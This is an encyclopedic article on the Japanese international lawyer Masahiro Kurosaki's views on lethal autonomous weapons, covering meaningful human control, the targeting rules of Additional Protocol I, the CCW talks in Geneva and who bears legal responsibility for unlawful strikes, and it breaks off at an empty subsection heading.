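# Masahiro Kurosaki on meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons systems

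## Kurosaki and the dispute over human control

The Japanese international lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki uses the term "lethal autonomous weapons system" (LAWS) for a weapons system that selects targets and decides to attack independently of human will. Since 2014, states have argued over whether to ban such systems, restrict them, or leave them to the existing law of war. Much of the argument concerns how large a role people must keep in the use of force. The best-known answer is "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed content. Kurosaki starts from existing law and asks whether a machine could obey the rules on attacks as well as a human commander does, who would be responsible if it did not, and how a state should check its weapons.

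Kurosaki is a professor at Tohoku University. From 2008 to 2026 he taught at the National Defense Academy, which trains future officers of Japan's Self-Defense Forces. According to Lawfare's contributor page, *Masahiro Kurosaki*, he also chairs a study group on international law at the Ministry of Defense, has represented Japan as a legal adviser in negotiations on humanitarian law, and has testified before a committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament. His own profile also lists a visiting fellowship at the US Naval War College. Four of his writings bear on autonomous weapons. In a 2020 chapter for Oxford University Press, "Towards the Special Computer Law of Targeting", he proposed a distinct body of law built around what machines can do. A Japanese chapter from the same year deals with autonomy and "constant care", the duty to take care to spare civilians at all times in all military operations.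 He also co-wrote a 2021 textbook on international law for defence practitioners. The fullest openly available statement of his views is an October 2022 article in the journal *Operations Research*, *科学技術・イノベーションと国際安全保障法制*, roughly "Science, Technology, Innovation and the Law of International Security".

### The law in question

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a war may fight. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on attacks:

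- Distinction obliges the parties to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive next to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to make sure that they respect distinction and proportionality.

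Japan is a party to the Protocol. The United States is not, though it accepts a good deal of the same law as custom.

Kurosaki sees the core of the legal controversy as whether a machine that selects and attacks targets on its own judgment can follow these rules at least as well as a human. Diplomats usually ask the broader question of what sort of human role the world should insist on.

### Control, judgment and interaction

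The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's article on the legal review of new weapons. The group used it in a 2013 policy paper on the United Kingdom's approach to unmanned systems, and by May 2014 it was in general use among diplomats. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, a lecturer at the University of British Columbia, found that the 2013 paper used the phrase in two ways. The group asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which sounds like a standard for using weapons. It also asked for a commitment not to develop systems that could attack without such control, which makes the phrase a test for banning a class of weapon. One contributor later explained that the group had meant "a set of processes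 and rules", not physical control.

Heather Roff, a scholar of the ethics of war, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave the idea of meaningful human control its most-cited grounding in a 2016 briefing paper. They started from two premises. The first was that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable. The second was that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The phrase probably spread so widely because both premises are easy to accept. But nearly every weapon that a military might want to buy falls between these two failures of control, and the premises alone do not show which of those weapons are acceptable.

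States have since tried to fill the gap. The UN Secretary-General's report of July 2024, which the Lieber Institute post summarises, lists abilities that humans would have to retain. They would need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law, and the ability to exercise the judgment that IHL requires. They would also have to be able to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, change the system's mission, and interrupt the system or switch it off. Zamani objects that the list mixes legal duties with engineering features and ignores differences between kinds of weapon. Nobody can recall certain munitions after launch, yet it is fairly easy to say who is accountable, because a person activated them.

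The United States prefers the term "human judgment". Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have argued that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. In their view, no single level of human judgment suits every context, and a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

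Diplomats use the broader term "human-machine interaction". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*, the group of government experts that meets in Geneva discussed this interaction in 2018 across the development, deployment and use of weapons, and noted that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on their use.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to strike, to search a valley for enemy radars for two hours. Someone who demands meaningful human control will want the operator to know what the sensor identifies as a radar and what civilian equipment in the valley might resemble one. The operator should also have set the limits of area and time and, under most versions of the requirement, should be able to call the drone off. Under the American formula, the commander's informed decision to launch in that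 valley on that day may be enough, even though nobody looks at the particular radar before the drone dives. Human-machine interaction covers everyone who designed, tested, programmed and launched the drone, but it leaves open how they divide the work and sets no minimum for the operator. It is the easiest of the formulas to agree on because it is so vague, which also makes it the least informative.

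Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who has studied how militaries choose targets, doubts an assumption behind all of this, that there is some identifiable person whose control one could measure. In a 2019 article in the journal *Global Policy*, she considered an ordinary air strike on a planned target. The pilot relies on a targeting cell, in which analysts have identified the building, planners have estimated the likely harm to civilians, specialists have matched a bomb to the structure, and legal advisers have reviewed the result. The pilot flies to the release point and drops a guided bomb, perhaps through cloud, on a target he or she cannot independently assess. If meaningful control requires the person who releases the weapon to understand the target and its surroundings, this pilot has little of it, yet nobody regards the strike as an autonomous attack.

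Ekelhof's lesson is that militaries spread control across an organisation, and that a rule based only on the last person in the chain will misdescribe even present practice. That seems right, and it counts against any version of meaningful human control that focuses on one operator at one moment. It does less to show that autonomous weapons raise no new problem. In the air strike, people made every judgment the law requires, even if the pilot made few of them. With the drone over the valley, software identifies the object as a radar after the last human decision. An advocate of human control can accept the pilot example and still ask who judged the object to be a radar.

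### How Kurosaki frames the dispute

Kurosaki does not choose among these formulas. He writes that states in Geneva are deadlocked over the proper form of 人間の関与 (*ningen no kan'yo*) or of human-machine interaction, and over whether rules should be a binding instrument, a political document or a code of conduct. The Japanese phrase means "human involvement", but he glosses it in English as "human control". The two are not equivalent, since a person can take part in a decision without having much control over it. The Japanese government also uses the word for involvement in its statements, but when Kurosaki paraphrases the government he changes the wording again, to weapons that humans "cannot control" (制御できない). He does not attach "meaningful" to any of these expressions or offer a test of how much involvement is enough, so the article should not be read as containing a theory of meaningful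 human control.

Kurosaki writes that the controversy over a total ban mainly concerns fully autonomous systems, in which no human takes part in the decision to attack. Many states already field "fire and forget" missiles, which track a target by themselves after a person has decided to launch. He thinks the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone that Ukraine has used against Russia, is probably in the same category. Whichever definitions one accepts, international law therefore does not prohibit autonomous functions in a weapon as such. The legal problem with these systems is how far developers can ensure compliance with the law before anyone uses them.

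The missile is an easy case because a human has usually picked the target. The loitering munition in the valley is harder to classify, because humans took part by launching it, but no person decided to strike that radar. Kurosaki's contrast between full autonomy and accepted autonomous functions does not settle which category it belongs to, and many of the weapons that states now argue about are of this kind.

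He also separates the ethical objection from the legal one. In a note he acknowledges the view that handing life-and-death decisions entirely to machines takes the humanity out of war, and he names the Stop Killer Robots campaign, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, as one of its proponents. He calls this a separate problem from the ability to comply with the law, and he pursues only the legal question, without trying to refute the ethical objection. Better machines could answer the complaint that machines cannot tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, but even a machine that never broke a rule would be open to the objection that no machine should decide to kill a person.

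Kurosaki still treats the weapons as real. Some states had called regulation premature without an agreed definition of LAWS. He points to a 2021 report in which a UN panel of experts described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel left it unclear whether the drone had killed anyone while choosing its own targets, so the report is weaker evidence of full autonomy in combat than he suggests. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, activists say that armed forces have used drones able to strike independently in some conflicts, but not yet widely.

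### Japan's position

Kurosaki quotes a November 2020 statement in which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the country has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, and will not research or develop equipment whose use is forbidden by international or domestic law. The ministry added that weapons systems with some autonomy have security value because they can reduce human error and save labour, and that Japan would continue to take part in international rule-making with its own security in mind. Kurosaki infers that the government has given up one category of weapon but kept open the possibility of developing others within the law.

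Japan's position has changed little since then. In March 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing principles and good practices for these technologies. In May 2024 it sent the United Nations a working paper, one of the national submissions that informed the Secretary-General's report that July. In the paper, Japan repeated that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement, affirmed that IHL applies, and asked for a discussion that balances humanitarian concerns against security. It also supported the Geneva talks as the place to make rules. Kurosaki's article is consistent with this policy, but it specifies the legal checks a state would have to carry out in more detail than the 2020 statement does.

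### The talks in Geneva

States conduct those talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In 2023 they told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group held thirty days of formal meetings over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026.

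That report contains the first description of LAWS that the group has agreed under this mandate. As quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers systems that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari regards this as a mixed success. Because the description depends on what a combination of components can do, it might cover sensors and software that only sometimes feed a weapon. It also differs from Kurosaki's usage, which refers to a machine that decides independently of human will rather than one that acts without an operator's intervention. The drone over the valley fits the experts' description fairly easily, if its strike would kill, but fits Kurosaki's only on a strict reading.

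The experts combined the rival formulas for the human role. A draft in CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listed a requirement of control and human judgment among the final report's elements when he presented it a few days after its adoption, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

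The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because a government can endorse the wording without changing what it does. In the same session, Russia called human control important for compliance with IHL but said that each state should decide its forms and methods. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

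The Review Conference, the CCW's periodic high-level meeting, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed that it launch negotiations on new rules. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act. The title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) still included the 2013 phrase, in a call to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

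The conference overran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed overnight. In the draft from about two o'clock, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been cut. Magnus Løvold is not a neutral witness, since he works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the ABC News story confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Løvold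 concluded that states which want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW.

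## Whether the law of targeting requires a human decision

In the part of his 2022 article on the use of weapons, Kurosaki goes through the rules of Additional Protocol I and shows how much they depend on circumstances that can change within minutes. In a hypothetical case that is not Kurosaki's, an army launches a loitering munition over a road behind the enemy's front. The munition is programmed to look for a common model of flatbed truck that the enemy has taken over to carry artillery shells. It finds one and follows it for two hours, during which the truck looks much the same from above.

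### The rules on attack, applied to one truck

At first the driver is a man in ordinary clothes with a rifle beside him. Article 44 normally obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, a fighter keeps combatant status if he carries his arms openly during each engagement, and while the enemy can see him deploying before an attack. Kurosaki concludes that the absence of a uniform does not show that someone is a civilian. (The article mainly settles who may claim prisoner-of-war status, and a soldier who hides his rifle does not thereby become a civilian. The attacker still has to work out which of the two the driver is.)

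A nearby explosion then injures the driver, who crawls out of the cab. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Kurosaki remarks that even a human on a battlefield would find it extremely hard to judge calmly whether these conditions are met.

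Suppose the driver of an ammunition truck is a local civilian. Under Article 51(3), civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The attacker must decide which acts count as direct participation and when they begin and end. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued guidance on this in 2009, which Kurosaki translated into Japanese. Under that guidance, driving ammunition to an active firing position at the front is direct participation, but delivering it from a factory to a port is too remote. The driver's status may therefore depend on the truck's destination, which a camera cannot show.

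The truck delivers its shells and takes on families who are leaving the area. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The truck met both conditions while it carried shells, but it probably meets neither now that it carries families. Kurosaki stresses that the rule sometimes forbids an army to attack military equipment and sometimes allows it to attack civilian property.

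Suppose dust now hides the load. If there is doubt, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. So the attacker has to assess both what it sees and how sure it is.

Later the truck collects more shells and parks beside a market. It is a lawful target again, but the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) requires the attacker to judge whether the harm to people nearby would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A good camera might count the people in the market, but it cannot show the military value of the shells, because that depends on the battle elsewhere. Destroying the shells gains little if the guns they were meant for no longer exist.

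The precautions in Article 57 include verifying the target, choosing means of attack that spare civilians, and cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Here the obvious precaution is to wait until the truck has left the market. The army made its last decision before any of these changes took place, so only the munition could detect them.

### The reasonable commander as a test for machines

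Kurosaki writes that these rules presuppose a human being who can perceive and assess the circumstances. Their standard is the "reasonable military commander", someone well placed to have the information available at the time. He cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The standard allows for honest error because it depends on what the attacker could have known rather than on what happened.

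Kurosaki derives a condition for LAWS from this standard. The complete system of sensors, software and robotics must be able to assess a situation on its own as well as the reasonable commander would, and its developers must be able to guarantee that it will do so predictably and reliably. Otherwise, he writes, one cannot rule out that using it will violate international law, which is a weaker claim than that every such use would be unlawful. He states the condition while explaining why some people want a ban, but he returns to the same standard in his own voice when he discusses what states should do. In 2022 he thought the technology fell short because AI systems were black boxes that could not show why they had reached a decision, and "explainable AI" was still a hope for the future.

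Predictability and reliability would not be enough by themselves. An anti-vehicle mine is fairly predictable and reliable, but it will destroy a truck full of families as readily as a truck full of shells. The test also compares the weapon's judgment with a commander's, though Kurosaki does not say how to measure the quality of that judgment. A munition that misidentified fewer trucks than human crews over a thousand trials might still make its few mistakes in cases that no sensible officer would get wrong. The test as he formulates it does not settle whether a better average is good enough, which is probably the most important thing a tester would need to know.

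According to Kurosaki, opponents of a ban answer that no commander who cared about the law would approve a system that was not predictable and reliable, and that people make mistakes too. Kurosaki partly agrees. He thinks that, depending on how the technology develops, machines may come to follow the rules better than people and so protect more victims of war. In support he cites Trabucco and Heller (2022), who compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers in *Beyond the Ban* and think the debate plays down the soldiers' limitations. Kurosaki does not claim that anyone has yet built a machine that follows the rules better than people.

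Kurosaki thinks the two camps differ mainly in how much they expect of technology. He takes the description of a stalemate between pessimists and optimists from the Israeli legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti. Their 2016 chapter, however, argues that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law obliges whoever uses force to exercise discretion, an argument that better technology would not defeat. Shany and Shereshevsky explain in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that the idea comes from administrative law, where officials with power over individuals are generally expected to consider the case in front of them. A program that fixes the answer in advance does not do that, however good the answer. Kurosaki's 2022 article adopts the diagnosis of a stalemate without discussing this argument, which makes the dispute look more like one about engineering than it is.

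### A special law for computers

Kurosaki had proposed his own solution two years earlier in "Towards the Special Computer Law of Targeting", a chapter published in October 2020 in Kreß and Lawless (2020), *Necessity and Proportionality in International Peace and Security Law*, after a preprint in January 2019. He summarises the chapter in a note in the 2022 article, saying that lawyers should reconstruct a law of armed conflict (LOAC) that has so far centred on humans, and seek a distinct law that makes the fullest use of technology's capacity to comply. More of his reasoning appears in Jensen (2020), *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, which cited the chapter before its publication. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, quotes Kurosaki as writing that the human-centred paradigm is "merely a product of the history of LOAC" and that lawyers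 should explore an alternative.

Kurosaki argues that the principle of proportionality developed through the standard of the reasonable commander but is not intrinsically tied to a commander's judgment. He says lawyers could adapt it to fully autonomous weapons through standards that reflect what those machines can do. He also argues that using machines instead of soldiers can save more civilians, because an army can expose a machine to destruction, but the law cannot strictly demand that soldiers give up their lives to protect civilians.

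That last point shows what a special law might contain. Suppose a truck speeds towards a checkpoint and might be carrying a bomb. A frightened soldier has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot. A robot could hold its fire until the threat was certain, at the risk of being blown up. A law written for robots could therefore require them to wait longer than the present law requires soldiers to wait. This is an inference from Kurosaki's premise. Neither his summary nor Jensen's quotations include any rules of the special law or a replacement for the word "excessive".

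Kurosaki also draws on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Opponents of autonomous weapons often invoke the clause, but Kurosaki answers that it protects only "the inhabitants and belligerents", so a weapon that spared more of them would serve its purpose. This argument is clever but deals with only part of the clause, because the public might object on grounds of conscience to a way of killing even if it killed fewer people.

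The chapter both describes the law and proposes changing it. Hardly anyone denies that proportionality already binds states that use autonomous weapons. No separate standard for computers exists, and Kurosaki asks only that lawyers explore one. He still uses the human commander as the standard when he describes the law in force in 2022.

The new standard would also be very hard to write. Jensen quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, who suspects that the terms of targeting law are vague by design, to leave room for context and later challenge. A system that learns from examples needs precise labels, and he thinks such labels can hardly exist for a rule of that kind. States would have to agree on how many people in the market may be killed to destroy a load of shells. They have avoided doing so since they adopted the Protocol in 1977, and they seem unlikely to start now.

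In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, Martin (2025) asks why and how IHL might need to change to govern autonomous weapons. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization through the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that military use of AI makes the law of targeting more mechanical and "objective". If so, practice may bring about some of the change Kurosaki wanted lawyers to design, without anyone having decided on it.

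### Whether existing law already requires a person

Jensen makes a stronger claim than Kurosaki about the law as it stands. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he surveyed what states had said, much of it in the Geneva talks, and found no consensus on the legal role of human decisions. He concluded that the law does not currently require a human decision to select and engage a target. In his second article, he examines Article 57 and finds that it prescribes an analysis but does not require a person to perform it. He argues that the standard should be the "best application possible" of the law, not the best "humanly possible".

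Jensen's argument from consensus shows that states have not agreed on a new rule about human judgment, but it cannot show what Article 57 already means. That article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen recounts that Switzerland and other delegations disliked the phrase when states were drafting the Protocol, because it might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. The delegates were arguing about which people should carry the duty. The question of machines had not come up, so their silence about it is weak evidence for either side.

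Humans retain some duty on any reading, because the Protocol binds states and their forces, and a munition cannot be a party to it. Jensen accepts this and places the duty on the commanders who send the weapon into battle, among others. Johansen (2018), in *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, states more precisely that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, though where remains an open question. Johansen's position is consistent with Kurosaki's remark that the rules presuppose a human, and it does not imply that a person must approve each target.

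The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 reissued in March 2026, makes the most detailed case for a stricter reading. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that determination to a machine process, although machines may carry out technical tasks. It does not infer that someone must watch every strike. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Before activating it, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

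The munition over the road would almost certainly fail this requirement. The ICRC gives a similar example, in which a weapon meant for converted utility trucks driven by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. It adds that a requisitioned civilian vehicle is a military objective only while the army is using it. By contrast, a radar or tank has a stable military character that a user can usually judge in advance. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly.

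Kurosaki and the ICRC would probably agree about today's truck-hunting munition. They would disagree about a future one that could reliably tell trucks carrying shells from trucks carrying families, and hold its fire when it found families. Under Kurosaki's test, the main legal obstacle would be gone if the munition did this as well as a reasonable commander. For the ICRC the obstacle would remain, because it holds that a person must determine that the truck is a military objective. Better sensors and software could overcome some of the ICRC's factual objections, such as that a weapon might confuse a soldier laying down a rifle with one about to shoulder it. But no improvement in machines would refute its claim that the law requires humans to make the judgment.

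The ICRC's reading of Article 57 is reasonable and seems to fit the text better than Jensen's, but states have not settled on it. In support, the ICRC can cite the Geneva experts, who wrote in 2019 that human judgment is "essential in order to ensure" that any use of these weapons complies with the law, and the 70 states that called for human control, judgment and involvement in 2022. Both statements treat the human role as a means to compliance. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, took that view to its conclusion in a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, saying that human control can be useful but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The ICRC concedes that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, which is one of its reasons for wanting a treaty.

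### The freedom not to shoot

Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa object to autonomous weapons even though they grant nearly everything Kurosaki hopes for, assuming that the weapons will obey IHL at least as well as soldiers do. They argue that the law of war permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so a human can choose not to. In their view, a machine without meaningful human control, which they define as a person's ability to intervene during the engagement, will use force to the full extent the law allows.

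Their central example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The rules would have allowed him to shoot, but he did not, partly because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". Similarly, the munition could lawfully kill a uniformed driver who was carrying shells and had stopped to change a tyre, but a person watching the screen might let him finish and go.

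Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on a person's freedom to depart from prescribed behavior for any reason, or for none that he or she could explain. They connect this freedom with human dignity. They do not base the case on compassion, because they know that soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty. They find some support for a legal requirement of human control in the general principles of IHL and rather more in human rights law. They call the requirement potentially revolutionary, so they are not claiming that Article 57 plainly contains it.

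This is a serious difficulty for the 2020 thesis. Kurosaki may be right that the law centred on humans because nobody else was available to fight, but Shany and Shereshevsky give a reason to keep it that way. The test in the 2022 article does not help him either, because it measures only compliance, which Shany and Shereshevsky have already conceded.

Kurosaki wrote before their article appeared, so any answer on his behalf has to be a reconstruction. The best one starts from his point about risk. The law leaves mercy optional partly because restraint can get a soldier killed. A machine has no life to lose, so a special law could make some of that mercy a duty, for instance by forbidding machines to fire on a lone soldier who threatens nobody. The driver with the flat tyre would then be spared every time, not only when the operator was kind. Kurosaki could also draw on Kevin Jon Heller, the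 co-author of *Beyond the Ban*, who replies to arguments from compassion in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that one must also count the occasions when soldiers show none and deliberately kill civilians.

The reply is strong as an argument about how many people survive, but it does not restore the choice that Shany and Shereshevsky value, since a machine that spares the driver under a rule has no more choice than one that kills him. It also depends on states accepting tighter limits on their machines than on their troops. The ICRC's 2009 guidance suggested that armed forces should use no more force than the situation requires, even against lawful targets, and that became one of its most disputed passages. A government that rejected such a limit for its soldiers might accept it for robots, which do not risk their lives by waiting, but it would give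 up part of the military advantage it bought them for.

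## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law

Kurosaki also reports a dispute about who is responsible for an unlawful attack. Supporters of a ban fear an "accountability gap", in which nobody is responsible for the violation because the machine made the decision to attack. Opponents reply that approving an unpredictable system for combat would plainly be a war crime, and that the risk of prosecution makes commanders unlikely to do it. They also argue that the harm comes from the weapon on the platform, not from autonomy itself. In their view, a human chose to put the weapon there, and whoever decided to use it is responsible for the result.

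Kurosaki reports both positions but does not develop a theory of liability in the article. Kurosaki cites a 2022 article by Guido Acquaviva on international criminal responsibility in a note, then turns to how states should check their weapons.

The argument about the choice of weapon is weak in the form he reports. Someone who mounts a large warhead on a drone is responsible for the size of the blast, but not necessarily for the drone mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle. Schmitt and Thurnher make a better argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013), the source he cites, based on the decisions to program and launch the system. They argue that an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a system that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix. In their view, a superior who ordered the attack is guilty of the same crime, and a superior who knew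 of it and did nothing is also criminally responsible. They were replying to Human Rights Watch, which had written in 2012 that there was "no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility" for the unlawful acts of such weapons.

### A means of fighting, never a party

In the article's first note, Kurosaki adds his own premise that a LAWS, because it is a weapons system, is only a means that a party to the conflict uses to fight. The term LAWS does not imply that the machine becomes a party and acts on its own account.

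Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". If a munition is only a means, as Kurosaki assumes, the relevant act is the soldiers' use of it, and the strike is a result of that act. A government therefore could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the machine chose the target and is not a person. In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found it unclear whether a machine could exercise part of a state's legal agency. Kurosaki's premise implies that it cannot.

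However, the premise does not identify a guilty individual. A state can break the law even if nobody in it meant to, but a criminal conviction depends on what a particular person intended or knew. Governments that justify human involvement on grounds of accountability, as Japan did in its 2024 working paper, have to say whether they mean state responsibility or individual criminal liability.

### Three kinds of responsibility

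Under international humanitarian law (IHL), a state is "strictly responsible" for everything the members of its armed forces do, according to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross. This includes the acts of a soldier who ignored orders. Someone must still show that the act broke a rule of IHL, but a violation of any rule is enough. The state may then owe compensation, but traditionally it owes this to another state, and individual victims have no right to it under IHL. State responsibility also does little to deter individuals, according to the Japanese international lawyer Shuichi Furuya, which is one reason lawyers want individual responsibility as well.

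To convict an individual, the International Criminal Court must normally find intent and knowledge under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. Additional Protocol I instead uses the word "wilfully". In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain that the ICRC and international tribunals read this to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but not negligence. They also point out that failing to take precautions breaches IHL but is not in itself a war crime, so a prosecutor can use it only as evidence of one.

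Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges commanders to prevent and suppress breaches by those under their command. Under Article 86, a superior is responsible for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or had information that should have led him to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible steps to stop it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to a military commander who "should have known" of crimes by forces under his control. Because this standard is easier to meet than intent, treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate could make it easier to hold the commander responsible.

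A machine does not fit that role, because the commander's liability depends on a crime that somebody else committed. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that machines cannot commit crimes. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), he compares a robot's internal states to those of the human immune system, which responds to what it detects but intends nothing. Nobody can punish a robot either, yet under Article 28 commanders are expected to hand offenders over for prosecution. A commander can therefore be liable for crimes by the soldiers who program and launch the weapon, but if they committed none, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

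### One mistaken strike, with three possible causes

Suppose a captain launches the truck-hunting munition over a road at dusk. It destroys a truck in which a family is moving its furniture, killing five people. Investigators find that the software misidentified the load under the tarpaulin as artillery shells.

#### A known fault

In the first version, trials had shown that the munition makes this mistake at dusk. The captain had read the warning in the manual but launched anyway, over a road full of refugees. The state is responsible because waiting for daylight was a feasible precaution. If the munition nearly always attacks covered lorries at dusk, the captain also knew that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events, so Article 30 is probably satisfied. A colonel who knew of the plan and let it go ahead may also be liable for failing to prevent the captain's crime.

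The case against the captain becomes much harder to make if the error is rare. If it happens once in 200 launches, a captain who launches one munition takes a small known risk. An army that launches a thousand should expect about five such strikes, and the chance that it will have none is below one per cent. In a sense its generals know that civilians will die by mistake, but no single launch meets the test in Article 30. A court would probably refuse to add the launches together, because the same reasoning might convict any general who ordered a thousand ordinary air strikes.

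Nishino tries to bring more of these cases within criminal law in *Criminal Responsibility of Combatants for War Crimes Committed with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article in a Japanese military journal. It replies to the criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend, who argued in 2023 that an operator would satisfy Article 30 only in exceptional cases, and that if an advanced system overrides reasonable safeguards, the law should accept that nobody is guilty. Nishino answers that the first question is how risky the weapon is. Present systems cannot reliably apply distinction or proportionality, and soldiers learn in training how often their weapons miss. If a soldier nevertheless uses such a system in a crowded area and civilians die, Nishino would normally infer intent.

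Nishino's main precedent is the Yugoslavia tribunal's conviction of the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić for the rocket attacks on Zagreb in May 1995, which killed seven people and wounded more than 200. The judges found that the rockets could not hit a specific target under the conditions in which his forces fired them. The comparison works for a munition nearly as indiscriminate as those rockets, but not well for one that errs once in 200 launches. The tribunal also accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt, whereas Nishino concedes that judges at the International Criminal Court have held that awareness of a mere possibility is not enough. A captain who took a small known risk might therefore be found guilty by some national courts, including Japanese ones, but not by the International Criminal Court.

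#### A fault that testing should have found

In the second version, nobody had tested the munition at dusk, though any competent tester would have. The state is still responsible. Boulanin and colleagues write that a state is presumptively responsible for harm its agents could reasonably have foreseen, even if none of them did. The duty to test weapons supports the same conclusion.

It is hard to find an individual who is guilty of a war crime. The captain believed that the munition worked. The testers were careless, but negligence does not meet even the standard of "wilfully". The Rome Statute also criminalises helping someone commit a crime, but only if the helper's purpose is to facilitate it, and here there was no crime to facilitate. Schmitt and Thurnher call the idea that designers might answer for war crimes "spurious", unless the designers built the system to commit them. The colonel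 perhaps should have known about the fault, but "should have known" in Article 28 refers to crimes by his forces, and they committed none. National criminal law or military discipline might still apply to the testers.

#### A fault that nobody could have foreseen

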